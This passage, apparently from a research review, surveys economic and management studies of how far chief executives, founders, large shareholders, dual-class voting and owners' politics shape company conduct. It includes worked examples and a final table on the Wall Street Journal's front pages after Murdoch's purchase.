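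Bertrand and Schoar took this problem into account. In one check, they averaged all of a manager's years at a company into a single observation, and their results held. But when Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to repeat the original study in *Revisiting Managerial “Style”*, they mostly got weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to companies where they had never worked and ran the same analysis. The random assignments generally produced manager effects as strong as the real ones.

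That seriously weakens the rise of four percentage points as evidence that leaders matter. The finding that managers take their habits with them to new companies is harder to dismiss, because a slow drift at one company has no obvious reason to match a drift at another. Managers who stay in one industry could experience the same trend at both companies, but most of the chief executives in Bertrand and Schoar's sample changed industry. Still, Fee and colleagues looked for habits that managers took with them and did not find any. Jarosiewicz and Ross suggested that a manager's style may be too complex to detect in financial accounts. That is possible, but it leaves less evidence for the claim that habits follow managers.

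### Managers who started work in a recession

*The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020, revised 2022) applied the same method to beta, which measures how strongly a company's share price moves with the stock market as a whole. If a company has a beta of 1.5, its share price tends to rise or fall by 15% when the market rises or falls by 10%. Including managers in the analysis increased how much of the variation in beta it explained by 7.16 percentage points. Hiring a manager a quarter of the way up the ranking of managers by their effect on beta lowered a company's beta by 0.201, and hiring one three quarters of the way up raised it by 0.161. The change appeared as soon as the manager arrived, and it lasted.

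Part of the difference dated from the start of managers' careers. Managers who entered the job market during a recession had an effect on beta 0.240 lower than that of other managers. Managers don't choose whether they graduate into a recession, so they did not adopt this part of their style, at least, to please employers.

However, it doesn't answer the objection about boards, because a board that wants a cautious company can look for a cautious manager, whatever made that manager cautious. Schoar and colleagues found no such hiring pattern in the characteristics they could observe, but they said they could not rule it out and did not present their results as causal. They found stronger manager effects in smaller companies and in companies without an independent board, which fits the theory that leaders matter most where fewer people can overrule them.

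An earlier paper, Schoar and Zuo's *Does the Market Value CEO Styles?* (2016), used share prices. They reasoned that if every kind of manager were plentiful, a company could always hire the kind it needed, and investors would learn nothing from the announcement of a new chief executive. They examined 2,249 changes of chief executive and used birth dates to estimate which managers had started work in a recession. When a manager who had started in a recession replaced one who had not, the company's shares beat its industry by an average of 1.19% over three days, compared with 0.10% when neither had.

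Schoar and Zuo concluded that the skills of recession-era managers are scarce and that investors were pleasantly surprised when a company hired one. If they are right, both accounts are partly true. The board decides what kind of leader it wants, but when it cannot find one, the company's conduct depends on who was available.

### How much of a company's performance is due to its chief executive

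Management researchers have asked more broadly how much of the difference in companies' profits is due to the people who run them. They take the return on assets of many companies over many years and divide its variation among the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive, usually in that order. The "CEO effect" is the variation that the earlier factors leave unexplained and that coincides with a change of chief executive. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, put the most common estimate at about 15%.

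Luck can produce a CEO effect too. Suppose a company's annual profit depends only on the roll of a die, and three chief executives serve four years each. The first rolls 2, 5, 1 and 2, the second 6, 4, 3 and 5, and the third 3, 4, 3 and 4. Their averages are 2.5, 4.5 and 3.5, and these differences account for 35% of the variation in profit. The second executive looks gifted and the first looks poor, although neither affected profit.

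Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tested how much of the measured CEO effect could be due to chance. In real data, the method attributed 17.7% of the variation in company profits to chief executives. He then replaced the profits with random numbers, kept everything else the same and repeated the calculation a hundred times. Chief executives could not have influenced these numbers, but the method still attributed an average of 13.3% of the variation to them. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

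Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies between 1993 and 2012 and got similar raw figures. They objected that Fitza had ignored the deduction for extra factors, which Bertrand and Schoar had used. In the dice example, the deduction cuts the 35% to 20%, and the reduced figure would average zero over many repetitions. They also preferred a multilevel model, which estimates how much chief executives' effects vary instead of treating each one's average as their effect.

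| Calculation | CEO effect in real profits | CEO effect in random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, standard method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, standard method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, with the deduction | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

On these figures, Quigley and Graffin were right that a sound method does not mistake independent random numbers for leadership. But real luck carries over from year to year. A hit product or a lost lawsuit can affect profits for several years, which can easily be most of a CEO's tenure. In *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect was almost indistinguishable from luck with either method. This is close to the objection about policies that drift, and neither the deduction nor the multilevel model automatically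 removes this problem.

The exchange did not produce an agreed figure. Estimates also depend on seemingly minor choices. When Quigley and Graffin entered chief executives into the analysis before year, industry and company, the raw effect rose from 18.0% to 52.8%. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) had already proposed a method that gives a much larger effect than the usual one. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found that the effect had grown considerably over 60 years. That growth is hard to attribute to chance unless something else about the data, such as how long chief executives stay, also changed. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other top managers and found that the other managers mattered, but less than the chief executive.

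For founder control, the size of the estimate may matter less than which companies the researchers excluded. Fitza and his critics both dropped companies that had only one chief executive throughout the period, because nobody can separate such a leader's influence from the company's other lasting features. A company that its founder has always run would therefore not appear in the data. Bertrand and Schoar's method also cannot isolate the influence of anyone who never changes employer.

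### When the chief executive is in hospital

Studying hospital stays avoids the problem that boards choose chief executives, because the company has the same one before, during and after the stay. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012 with the country's hospital records. They compared each company's performance when its chief executive was in hospital with its performance under the same person in other years. Since the Danish state pays for nearly all hospital care, medical bills were unlikely to distort the results.

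An executive's ten-day hospital stay cut operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. Investment and asset growth also fell, and financial distress became more likely. People who go into hospital are usually away from work for much longer than the stay itself, which may help explain the size of the effect. An employee who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for someone who was never admitted.

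Sickness and poor results could go together for other reasons. A failing company might make its chief executive ill, so Bennedsen and colleagues looked separately at conditions that medical research does not link to stress. An executive might put off treatment until business was slow, so they also looked at the deadliest diseases, which few people would delay treating. Because the head of a thriving company might hurry back to work, they predicted the length of each hospital stay from how often the same condition led to long stays across Denmark. The effect remained in all three checks. Companies also did no worse than usual in the years before a chief executive fell ill.

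When other senior managers went into hospital, the damage was about half as large. A chief executive's hospital stay did more damage when the executive was young, the company was growing quickly, or its industry relied on highly educated staff. The damage was also large in family businesses and in companies with no board, where power is concentrated. Several of these conditions apply to AI companies, but the Danish companies were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches. A company with thousands of employees may cope better with an absence.

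The Danish study is the best evidence in this group that chief executives affect their companies. Fee and colleagues found no abnormal changes after leaders died, but that may be because a dead chief executive is replaced and a sick one usually is not. The Danish results show that a company suffers when nobody is fully doing the job, not that a different person would have led it in a different direction.

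*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010), an earlier paper by the same team, found that Danish companies' performance declined when a chief executive died, but also when the chief executive lost a spouse, parent or child. Deaths of board members had no comparable effect. A bereaved chief executive has less time and attention for the company, but presumably wants much the same things for it as before.

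### Skill, belief or taste

A manager effect can come from a leader's values, beliefs about what will be profitable, or skill at carrying out a plan. Most of the evidence points towards beliefs and skill.

Bertrand and Schoar found that chief executives with a business degree based investment more on their company's market value and less on its cash, as textbooks recommend. Their companies' return on assets was about 1.2 percentage points higher. Betzer, Lee and colleagues studied 164 sudden deaths and 345 other exogenous departures and concluded that chief executives with broad experience add to shareholder value. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos used a theoretical model to show that small differences in expertise can lead to very different policies in a complex business, because managers give most of their attention to what they already understand. A former researcher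 and a former salesman might therefore run an AI company quite differently, even if they agreed about its purpose.

The recession studies are more ambiguous. An executive who started work in a slump may have learned that slumps are more dangerous than other people think, which is a belief, or may dislike risk, which is closer to a value. Either would lead the company to carry little debt.

Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, concluded from market reactions that many chief executives reduce shareholder value, and that it tends to rise when old ones die. Bertrand and Schoar found that managers who bought more companies tended to earn lower returns. Those managers may have enjoyed running a larger company or overestimated what acquisitions would earn, and the low returns are consistent with both explanations. Some researchers have looked for more direct evidence of executives'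 values in their political donations.

The policies in these studies are also unlikely to reflect moral convictions. Few people care deeply about the right ratio of debt to capital, and a manager who follows the market on debt might still refuse to sell a product she thought was dangerous. The lack of change that Fee and colleagues found in borrowing and investment is therefore only weak evidence about whether a new leader would change an AI company's decisions on military customers or open release.

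The explanation that boards pick leaders to suit a policy also applies poorly to a founder with most of the votes, because no board hired the founder or can easily replace them.

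## Studies of founders, large shareholders and unequal voting rights

Comparing a company before and after a change of chief executive reveals little about a founder who never leaves. Large shareholders can be easier to study because they may hold stakes in several companies at once. Economists can look for the same patterns across those companies, much as they did with executives who changed jobs. If an investor dislikes debt and can influence how much her companies borrow, they should borrow less than similar companies do.

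### Large shareholders and their habits

Cronqvist and Fahlenbrach (2007), in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Policies*, looked for such habits at large listed US companies. They followed 1,642 shareholders, each with more than 5% of a company's stock, from 1996 to 2001, according to Newswise's *Large Shareholders Impact Companies Profitability Policies*, a press release on an early draft. They then estimated a fixed effect for each shareholder, as Bertrand and Schoar had done for managers.

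Shareholders differed in their approach to growth, debt and chief executives' pay, and in their companies' return on assets (yearly profit divided by the value of what a company owns). When shareholders are ranked by this return, the companies held by the one a quarter of the way up earned 3 percentage points less than average, and those held by the one three quarters of the way up earned 7 points more. The gap is probably too large for shareholders' influence alone to explain. A shareholder with stakes in two or three companies may have been lucky over a period as short as six years.

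The kind of owner mattered too. Activist investors such as Warren Buffett, pension funds, private equity firms and companies that owned stakes in other companies had strong effects, while banks and trusts had little effect. *Block Diversity and Governance* (2024) likewise found clear differences in governance between companies whose large shareholders are financial institutions, such as Target, and those with other kinds of large shareholder, such as Walmart, where the Walton family holds nearly half the shares.

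These patterns could arise without any influence, because an investor who likes low debt can buy shares in companies that already have little of it. Cronqvist and Fahlenbrach therefore compared each company's policies before and after the shareholder arrived. The policies changed only afterwards, which suggests influence. The exception was mutual funds, which seemed to pick companies that already suited them.

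Mutual funds have good reason to behave differently. An investor who wants to change a company pays the cost herself but shares the gain with every other shareholder. According to *Blockholders*, a survey of research on large shareholders, she will intervene only if her share of the increase in the company's value exceeds her cost. If the change would add $100 million and cost her $8 million, it is worthwhile for her with a 10% stake but not with a 5% stake. She may also prefer to do nothing and sell her shares before other investors realise she hasn't intervened. A founder who sells enough shares to escape the problem, however, gives up control.

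The timing test cannot rule out that an investor may have bought because she expected a change that would have happened anyway. *Estimating the Effects of Large Shareholders Using a Geographic Instrument* (Becker, Cronqvist and Fahlenbrach, 2011) addresses this problem. It uses the fact that rich individuals tend to buy large stakes in companies near their homes, so a company with many wealthy neighbours is more likely to have such a shareholder, whatever its policies are. It concludes that these shareholders have a large effect even after allowing for selection. The method assumes that wealthy areas do not affect companies in other ways, for example by attracting better managers.

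The published version of the shareholder study (2009) found larger effects when a shareholder owned more of the company, sat on its board, helped to manage it or was a single decision-maker. A controlling founder often meets most of these conditions, so there is good reason to expect founders to matter more than ordinary investors. But the policies were again mostly financial. Cronqvist and Fahlenbrach also attributed the differences to "beliefs, skills, or preferences" without separating the three.

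### When votes exceed the economic stake

In theory, a controller shows less restraint when her economic stake is small. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, tested this on 503 US companies between 1995 and 2003. On average, the companies' directors and officers held 66.8% of the votes but only 39.4% of the economic stake. For each company, Masulis and colleagues divided the share of votes by the economic stake. A ratio of one means that votes match ownership, and the average was about 2.2.

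They then estimated what happens when this ratio rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differ. One standard deviation was roughly 1.5 to 2 in their samples.

| What they measured | Estimated change when the ratio rises |
|---|---|
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of company cash | 8 cents lower |
| Chief executive's yearly pay, which averaged $3.54 million | $1.05 million higher |
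| Share-price reaction to an acquisition over five days | 1.04 percentage points lower |
| Chance that the reaction is negative | 6.3 percentage points higher |

The first result is the least certain statistically, and it reflects what investors expected. They valued the company's cash less when insiders had more freedom to waste it. The effect on pay was larger when the chief executive belonged to the controlling group, as one would expect if controllers were rewarding themselves.

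Controllers also persisted with deals that investors disliked. For the quarter of acquisitions with the worst share-price reactions, Masulis and colleagues estimated a 9.3% chance of withdrawal when controllers' share of the votes was closest to their share of ownership, and a 0.6% chance when it exceeded their ownership most. Companies withdrew only 24 of the 434 deals in this analysis, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

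Together these results are fairly good evidence that extra votes give leaders more discretion, but much weaker evidence of what leaders want. High pay serves a leader's financial interest, and a bad acquisition may come from vanity or a mistaken forecast. A controller who turned away customers on moral grounds would not stand out on any of these measures.

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled the list of companies that Masulis and colleagues used. They found that a company was worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake, and less when insiders had more votes. But the votes may not have caused the lower value, because a founder who expects trouble with investors may insist on extra votes, and that trouble could itself lower the company's value. To address this, Gompers and colleagues repeated the analysis using factors that predict whether a company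 has dual-class shares but should not affect its value in other ways. The estimates were similar in size but less certain.

Founders are also only part of these samples. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) identified who controlled companies that listed between 1994 and 2019. It found that the controllers varied widely and that many companies did not fit the founder-controlled model.

### How the effect changes with a company's age

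An average across all dual-class companies can hide how their valuations change with age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, found that among US companies from 1980 to 2019, investors valued dual-class companies more highly than single-class ones when they first listed, but this premium tended to disappear as the companies aged. An earlier version, *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (2018), put the premium at 11% at the end of the year of listing. Cremers and colleagues thought the premium might come from founders' vision and leadership, and might fade because the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake gradually widens.

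However, founders who can persuade investors to accept fewer votes may simply have better businesses. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) therefore studies companies that changed their share structure. Its records from 1971 to 2022 include about 230 companies that adopted dual-class shares and about 350 that gave them up.

They measured value by Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets. They compared the change in q at each company that switched to dual-class shares with the change at companies that did not. If q rises from 1.5 to 1.8 at a company that switches, and from 1.5 to 1.6 at similar companies over the same years, the estimated effect is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. This estimate is fair only if q would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, as it had in the years before the switch.

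Adopting dual-class shares raised q by 0.21 in the first year. Much of the gain lasted for another five years, but almost none was left after ten. The number of patents also rose and stayed higher. At companies that gave up dual-class shares, both q and the number of patents fell, and only q later recovered.

Investors seemed to expect something like this. When a company no more than 12 years old announced it would adopt dual-class shares, its share price outperformed the market by 2.9% on average. The reaction at older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower, a slight fall relative to the market.

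Kim and colleagues explained the pattern with a model of a founder who works hard at first and later takes a growing share of the company's income for private ends. After *t* years, that share is

φ(1 − e^(−τ*t*)),

where φ is the most he will ever take and τ is how quickly he becomes entrenched. If φ is 20% and τ is 0.1, he takes about 8% after five years, 13% after ten and 17% after twenty. If each share had one vote, shareholders would dismiss him once the hard work was done. He can foresee this, so he works less hard in the first place. Secure control makes the company more productive, but it also lets the founder take more as the years pass.

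In this model, the founder's private goals include projects that lose money but please him, and a moral cause could be one of them. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether such a project is a moral cause or a perk. Kim and colleagues found that older dual-class companies adjusted their investment less when opportunities changed, which suggests that controllers protect what they have built. A founder who keeps an old project going may be attached to it or may still expect it to make money.

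Companies also choose when to switch, and a founder might ask for extra votes just as a promising invention nears completion. The evidence against this explanation is reasonably good. Value and patents changed mainly in industries where the founder's investment would be hard to use elsewhere, as the model predicts. A separate comparison using differences between stock exchanges' rules in the early 1980s showed a similar rise in value.

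### Companies run by their founders

In *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found that founders ran about 11% of the largest listed US companies. These companies spent more on research and capital investment than companies run by successors, made acquisitions closer to their existing business, and had better stock performance.

This fits the idea that founders matter, but founders who fail often lose the job or the company before it becomes large, so those still running big companies are disproportionately the successful ones. Their spending on research may reflect a love of technology, but the high returns are at least as consistent with good judgement about what would be profitable.

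*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) tests whether company results vary more when the CEO has more power, which does not require guessing what leaders prefer. A group tends to block or dilute unusual ideas, while one powerful person can carry them out, whether they are brilliant or terrible. Suppose one founder's plan would gain 30 and another's would lose 30, and a strong board would cut either plan to a third of its size. The average result is zero with or without the boards, but results range from −30 to 30 without them and from −10 to 10 with them.

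Adams and colleagues treated chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, also held the other top titles or were the only manager on the board. Share returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives. This could be partly because founders choose unpredictable businesses, where returns would vary no matter who was in charge. Statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers can measure.

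Deaths are a cleaner test, and they seem to harm young companies much more than the large listed ones in the executive studies. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), the economists Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied the deaths of more than 500 Norwegian entrepreneurs and found large, lasting damage to their companies' performance, including at companies that had begun to mature. The effect was greater when the founder had more education or skill.

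That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that markets determine what a young company does and that anyone could run it. It is weaker evidence about values, because Becker and Hvide's study, like the Danish hospital study, measured how well companies did, and a company can do badly while following exactly the policies its founder would have chosen.

### The dispute over permanent control

Legal scholars disagree about how long founders should keep this power. Goshen and Hamdani argue that control protects a founder's vision. They would let her run the business as she thinks best, and have courts police deals in which she takes more than her share of the proceeds. On this view, an early deadline for ending her control could let sceptical investors abandon her plan before it has had time to work.

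Bebchuk and Kastiel replied in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that even a founder who is the best leader when the company lists may not be the best one decades later, because markets change and founders age. As a controller sells shares, she also bears less of the cost of her mistakes, and she has little reason to give up power voluntarily. Suppose a founder owns 5% of a company that is worth $10 billion under her control and would be worth $11 billion without it. Her share of the improvement would be $50 million, so she will keep control if it is worth more than that to her, even though the other shareholders lose $950 million.

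Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a sunset clause, under which the extra votes expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders agree to extend them. The fading premium supports their concern. Kim and colleagues, however, found a possible drawback to sunset clauses. When companies gave up dual-class shares, value fell at those without a sunset clause but did not noticeably change at those with one. They suggested that founders who expect to lose control may put less into the company from the start, leaving less value to lose when their control ends.

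SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 revived the dispute. The listing was the largest on record and left Elon Musk with more than 80% of the votes and an economic stake of about 42%, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026). Unlike the 5% owner in the example, Musk would bear a large part of the cost of any mistake. The Council of Institutional Investors, which has long opposed dual-class shares, warns that a "founder-knows-best approach" can entrench management. Many investors seem not to mind, and one strategist told Reuters that most investors no longer consider voting rights valuable.

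Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, defended founder control and opposed fixed deadlines for ending it. They pointed to Alphabet, whose founders kept funding artificial intelligence and self-driving cars for years while analysts urged them to cut the spending. They also found that more than half of the ten best-performing dual-class companies of the past two decades had controllers who had stayed for over 20 years. All of those controllers did better after their first ten years than during them.

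Choosing the ten best performers guarantees a favorable result. Sonnenfeld and Tian acknowledged that dual-class companies also include spectacular failures, such as Hollinger International, whose head, Conrad Black, treated its assets as his own. This mix of great successes and disasters is consistent with the idea that powerful leaders produce more variable results.

Adams and Ferreira, two of the economists who had studied powerful chief executives, reviewed the wider evidence after the listing. They found that the proportion of newly listed US companies with unequal votes had risen from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, and that founder-led technology companies accounted for much of the recent growth. They considered the evidence on whether dual-class shares raise or lower a company's value inconclusive, and noted that the arrangement protects mistaken founders as well as those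 with good ideas.

They also questioned whether unequal votes keep leaders in place. Chief executives of dual-class companies did not stay in office longer than those of other companies. But a chief executive's tenure may be a poor measure of control, because a controller can hand over the job and still choose the board.

Some theorists argue that dual-class shares can make it easier to replace a controller. If 15% of the shares carry most of the votes, a better owner has to buy only those shares, and the buyer and seller have less to negotiate. This works only if the extra votes pass to the buyer. High-vote shares often convert to ordinary shares when sold, in which case the founder cannot sell control intact.

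### When a vision is only a forecast

Both sides of the legal dispute are arguing mainly about money. Goshen and Hamdani want to protect a founder who thinks she knows better than investors what will be profitable, and Bebchuk and Kastiel doubt that she will keep knowing better. But a view about what will be profitable is a belief rather than a value. Alphabet's founders may have cared deeply about artificial intelligence for its own sake, but if they also expected spending on it to make the company richer, the spending wasn't a sacrifice. Their control allowed them to spend the money, but it doesn't show which motive led them to do so.

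Even a founder who openly asks for more power may have several reasons. When Musk demanded more control of Tesla, which has a single class of shares, he explained that he did not "feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted". He might have feared what someone else would do with the robots, thought a successor would waste a profitable idea, or simply wanted to stay in charge.

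Researchers cannot answer such questions from share prices, which can fall whether a founder spends the company's money on a cause, on himself or on a bad idea. Some of the lost premium at older dual-class companies could result from decisions based on sincere principles, but none of these studies measures how much.

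## Studies that measure leaders' politics and compare it with company conduct

The Federal Election Commission publishes Americans' political donations, which give researchers a rough guide to a business leader's values. They can estimate a chief executive's politics without asking her, then compare the estimate with what her company does. At news companies, they can also measure the political content of the product.

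### Turning donations into a score

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, scored 249 US chief executives by their donations in the ten years before they took the job. Such scores are based on the share of a person's donations that went to one party. On a scale from 0 (entirely Republican) to 1 (entirely Democratic), an executive who made six donations to Democrats totalling $3,000 and two to Republicans totalling $9,000 would score 0.75 by number and 0.25 by value. Researchers often average several such shares so that one large cheque to a friend's campaign doesn't determine the score.

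The ten-year window ends before the executive takes over because chief executives may donate to politicians who can help their companies. Ending it then also means that the company's later conduct can't have caused the donations.

Chin and colleagues compared the scores with changes in each company's social responsibility, a broad term for how it treats its workers, its neighbours and the environment. Companies with liberal chief executives made greater advances. To find out whether power mattered, researchers can estimate an equation like this one:

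advance = *a* + *b* × liberalism + *c* × power + *d* × (liberalism × power) + other factors.

The expected gap between a fully liberal and a fully conservative chief executive is then *b* + *d* × power. A positive *d* means that politics matters more when the executive has more power. Chin and colleagues found a positive *d*, as the owner-values account predicts. The result also weakens the objection that boards choose the policy first and then hire someone to carry it out. A board that wanted more social responsibility might hire a liberal, but it is less obvious why her politics would matter more if she had more power. The result doesn't rule out the objection, because powerful executives may differ from others in ways the study didn't measure.

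Liberal chief executives also kept up their efforts when the company had been doing badly, while conservative ones cut back. In a summary on Social Science Space (2013), a site about social research, the researchers called the conservatives "fair weather supporters" and took the liberals' persistence as evidence that their values overrode circumstances. This is about as close as these studies come to observing a costly choice. But people tend to see practical merit in what they already favour, so a liberal executive may keep a programme going through a bad year because she expects it to attract customers. Researchers can't tell from her donations whether she would keep it if she thought it lost money.

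Several other studies have found similar results. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky (2011), in *Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to Go Green?*, used ratings from the research firm Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini and found higher scores at companies with Democratic founders, chief executives or directors. Scores also varied with the location of a company's headquarters, which could reflect local customers, staff or law. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) covers 751 chief executives and reports that liberal ones had better records on both responsible and irresponsible conduct. The strength of the link depended on which party held the presidency.

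Bayat and Goergen (2025) found a similar pattern in payouts to shareholders. Between 1997 and 2019, S&P 500 companies whose chief executives donated to conservatives paid higher dividends. Bayat and Goergen argued that politics affects how a leader ranks the interests of shareholders and employees. In Bertrand and Schoar's study, dividends were also the policy that managers carried most consistently from job to job, so some of what looked like a personal financial style may have reflected the managers' politics.

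Not every study finds the link. Petrenko and colleagues (2016), for example, found that chief executives' politics did not predict their companies' social responsibility. The evidence as a whole still favours some influence, at least over policies that a leader can change without endangering the company, but it is much less clear how much of the difference between companies this influence explains.

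### Whose politics, the leader's or the staff's?

*Red, blue, and purple firms* (Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick, 2017) measured the politics of whole companies instead of their leaders, using the political donations of employees at Fortune 500 companies. Staff politics also predicted advances in social responsibility. The link appeared stronger where such practices were rare in the industry, where the business depended heavily on skilled people, and where the chief executive had been at the company a long time.

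If employees influence what a company does, that supports the constraint account. Their views plausibly matter more when the company has no industry custom to follow and can't easily replace them, and both conditions hold for AI developers. The finding about long-serving chief executives could mean that they absorbed the views of the people around them, or that they spent years hiring people who agreed with them.

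Companies differ in their politics. Hambrick told Penn State that a donor's employer predicted the donor's party much better than whether the donor lived in a red or a blue state. People choose employers partly for their values, and employers also choose whom to hire. CEIBS's *Do CEOs Affect Employees’ Political Choices?*, which covers about 1,500 large US companies between 1999 and 2014, reports that employees gave almost three times more to candidates whom their chief executive supported. The researchers concluded that chief executives encourage these donations, but some of the agreement could have other causes. For example, if a new law threatened the whole industry, the chief executive and the staff would both have reason to support a senator who opposed it.

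Political agreement among top executives seems to develop over time. *Selection or Socialization* (Hudson, 2025) followed top management teams at 823 US companies over 21 years. It found only weak evidence that companies selected executives for shared politics, but executives' politics moved closer to the chief executive's the longer they worked together. If ordinary employees' politics shift in the same way, a score for staff politics partly reflects the leader's politics.

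Suppose ten companies have liberal leaders and staff, and ten others have conservative leaders and staff. If the first ten do more for the environment, the comparison can't show whether the leaders or the staff were responsible. Companies whose leaders and staff have different politics are more informative. If a company with liberal staff appoints a conservative chief executive and its conduct changes within a year or two, while most of the staff remain, the leader probably caused the change. If its conduct stays the same, something other than the leader is keeping it that way. Where leaders and staff nearly always share the same politics, there are few such companies to study, so estimates of either group's influence will be unreliable.

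Later researchers cite Gupta and colleagues as another case in which the chief executive's politics did not predict social responsibility. This could mean that the staff matter more, or that the leader's influence works through the staff, in which case an analysis that holds staff politics constant would hide that influence.

This is even harder with founders, because a founder hires the first employees and they help hire the next. If the staff later stop her from abandoning the company's mission, they do constrain her, but they may be defending the values she hired them for.

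### Scoring a newspaper by its phrases

Ratings of social responsibility depend on the raters' judgement. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) relied much less on judgement, because it scored the political slant of US newspapers by comparing their language with that of members of Congress.

Their simplest example is the federal tax on assets left at death. In Congress in 2005, Republicans used the phrase "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. That year the *Washington Post* printed "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative *Washington Times* printed it 1.3 times as often.

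Gentzkow and Shapiro used software to find more phrases of this kind. It counted two- and three-word phrases in the official record of Congress and dropped those that were too rare or too common in newspapers to be useful. It then kept the 1,000 that most clearly distinguished the parties. For each phrase, they estimated how its share of a member's language changed with *y*, the share of the vote in the member's constituency that went to George W. Bush in 2004:

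share of phrase *p* = *a*ₚ + *b*ₚ × *y*.

If *b*ₚ is positive, members from more Republican areas use the phrase more. They then looked for the value of *y* that best fitted each newspaper's own use of the phrases, *f*ₚ:

slant = Σ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) / Σ *b*ₚ².

Suppose there were only two phrases, and *y* is Bush's share of the vote in a member of Congress's constituency. The member uses "death tax" with a share of 0.1 + 0.4*y* and "estate tax" with a share of 0.5 − 0.4*y*. If a newspaper's share for "death tax" is 0.28, that implies a *y* of 0.45, and if its share for "estate tax" is 0.34, that implies a *y* of 0.40. The formula combines them as (0.4 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.16) / 0.32 = 0.425. The newspaper's language is therefore closest to that of a member whose constituency gave Bush 42.5% of the vote.

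The real scores are noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro scored members of Congress by the same method, the scores had a correlation of 0.61 with how the members' constituencies voted. Politics therefore accounted for 37% of the variation in scores (0.61 squared), and the rest was noise. The share of noise is probably similar for newspapers.

### How much readers explain, and how little owners do

Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 newspapers with a combined 74% of the country's daily circulation. They left out four with no clear local market, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and compared the scores of the rest with the politics of their areas and who owned them.

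Readers' politics explained about 22% of the variation in slant between newspapers in the same state. The owner's identity explained about 4%, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If noise really makes up 63% of the variation, readers' politics account for roughly 60% of the rest and the owner's identity for about 10%.

Newspapers with the same owner had similar slant scores, with a correlation of 0.29, mostly because chains tend to buy papers in similar places. When Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for each paper's state and its readers' politics, the correlation fell to 0.09. They also used donations by newspaper executives and companies to measure owners' politics, and found no reliable relationship with slant, though the number of companies was small.

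Newspapers can also influence how their readers vote, which could produce the same pattern. To check for this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance to predict each area's politics, since local newspapers are unlikely to affect how often people go to church. The relationship between readers' politics and a newspaper's slant was about as strong as before.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's explanation is commercial. Right-leaning papers sold better in neighbourhoods with more Republican donors, and left-leaning papers sold better where there were fewer. They estimated that moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant would reduce a typical paper's circulation by about 18%, although the true figure could be much smaller or larger. The average paper's slant was 0.473, and the most profitable slant would have been 0.460.

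They also found little sign that reporters determined a paper's slant. Reporters in newspapers' Washington bureaus mostly live in Washington, but the slant of their stories followed the politics of readers back home about as closely as the rest of the paper did. This closely fits the constraint account, with customers as the constraint. Readers had this effect even though most of these papers had no competing local daily that readers could switch to.

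Gentzkow and Shapiro warned that a broad average could miss an owner's influence on particular subjects. They cited Gilens and Hertzman, who found that newspapers covered a 1996 telecommunications law more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. Those owners seem to have influenced the coverage to protect a financial interest rather than a value.

### When a new owner takes over

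In August 2007 Rupert Murdoch bought *The Wall Street Journal* from the Bancroft family. He offered 67% more than the share price, but some of the family still resisted because they worried about how he might run the paper. *Changing Owners, Changing Content* (Archer and Clinton, 2017) compared the paper's weekday front pages and editorials before and after the sale with those of *The New York Times*. Both papers had the same events to cover, so a change at the *Journal* alone is unlikely to be due to the news.

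| Share of items | *Journal* before | *Journal* after | *Times* before | *Times* after | *Journal*'s extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page stories about politics | 29.9% | 47.1% | 59.8% | 66.6% | about 11 points |
| The same, without campaign stories | 29.2% | 45.6% | 58.3% | 63.2% | about 12 points |
| Political stories on the top half of the front page | 14.6% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 37.2% | 17 points |
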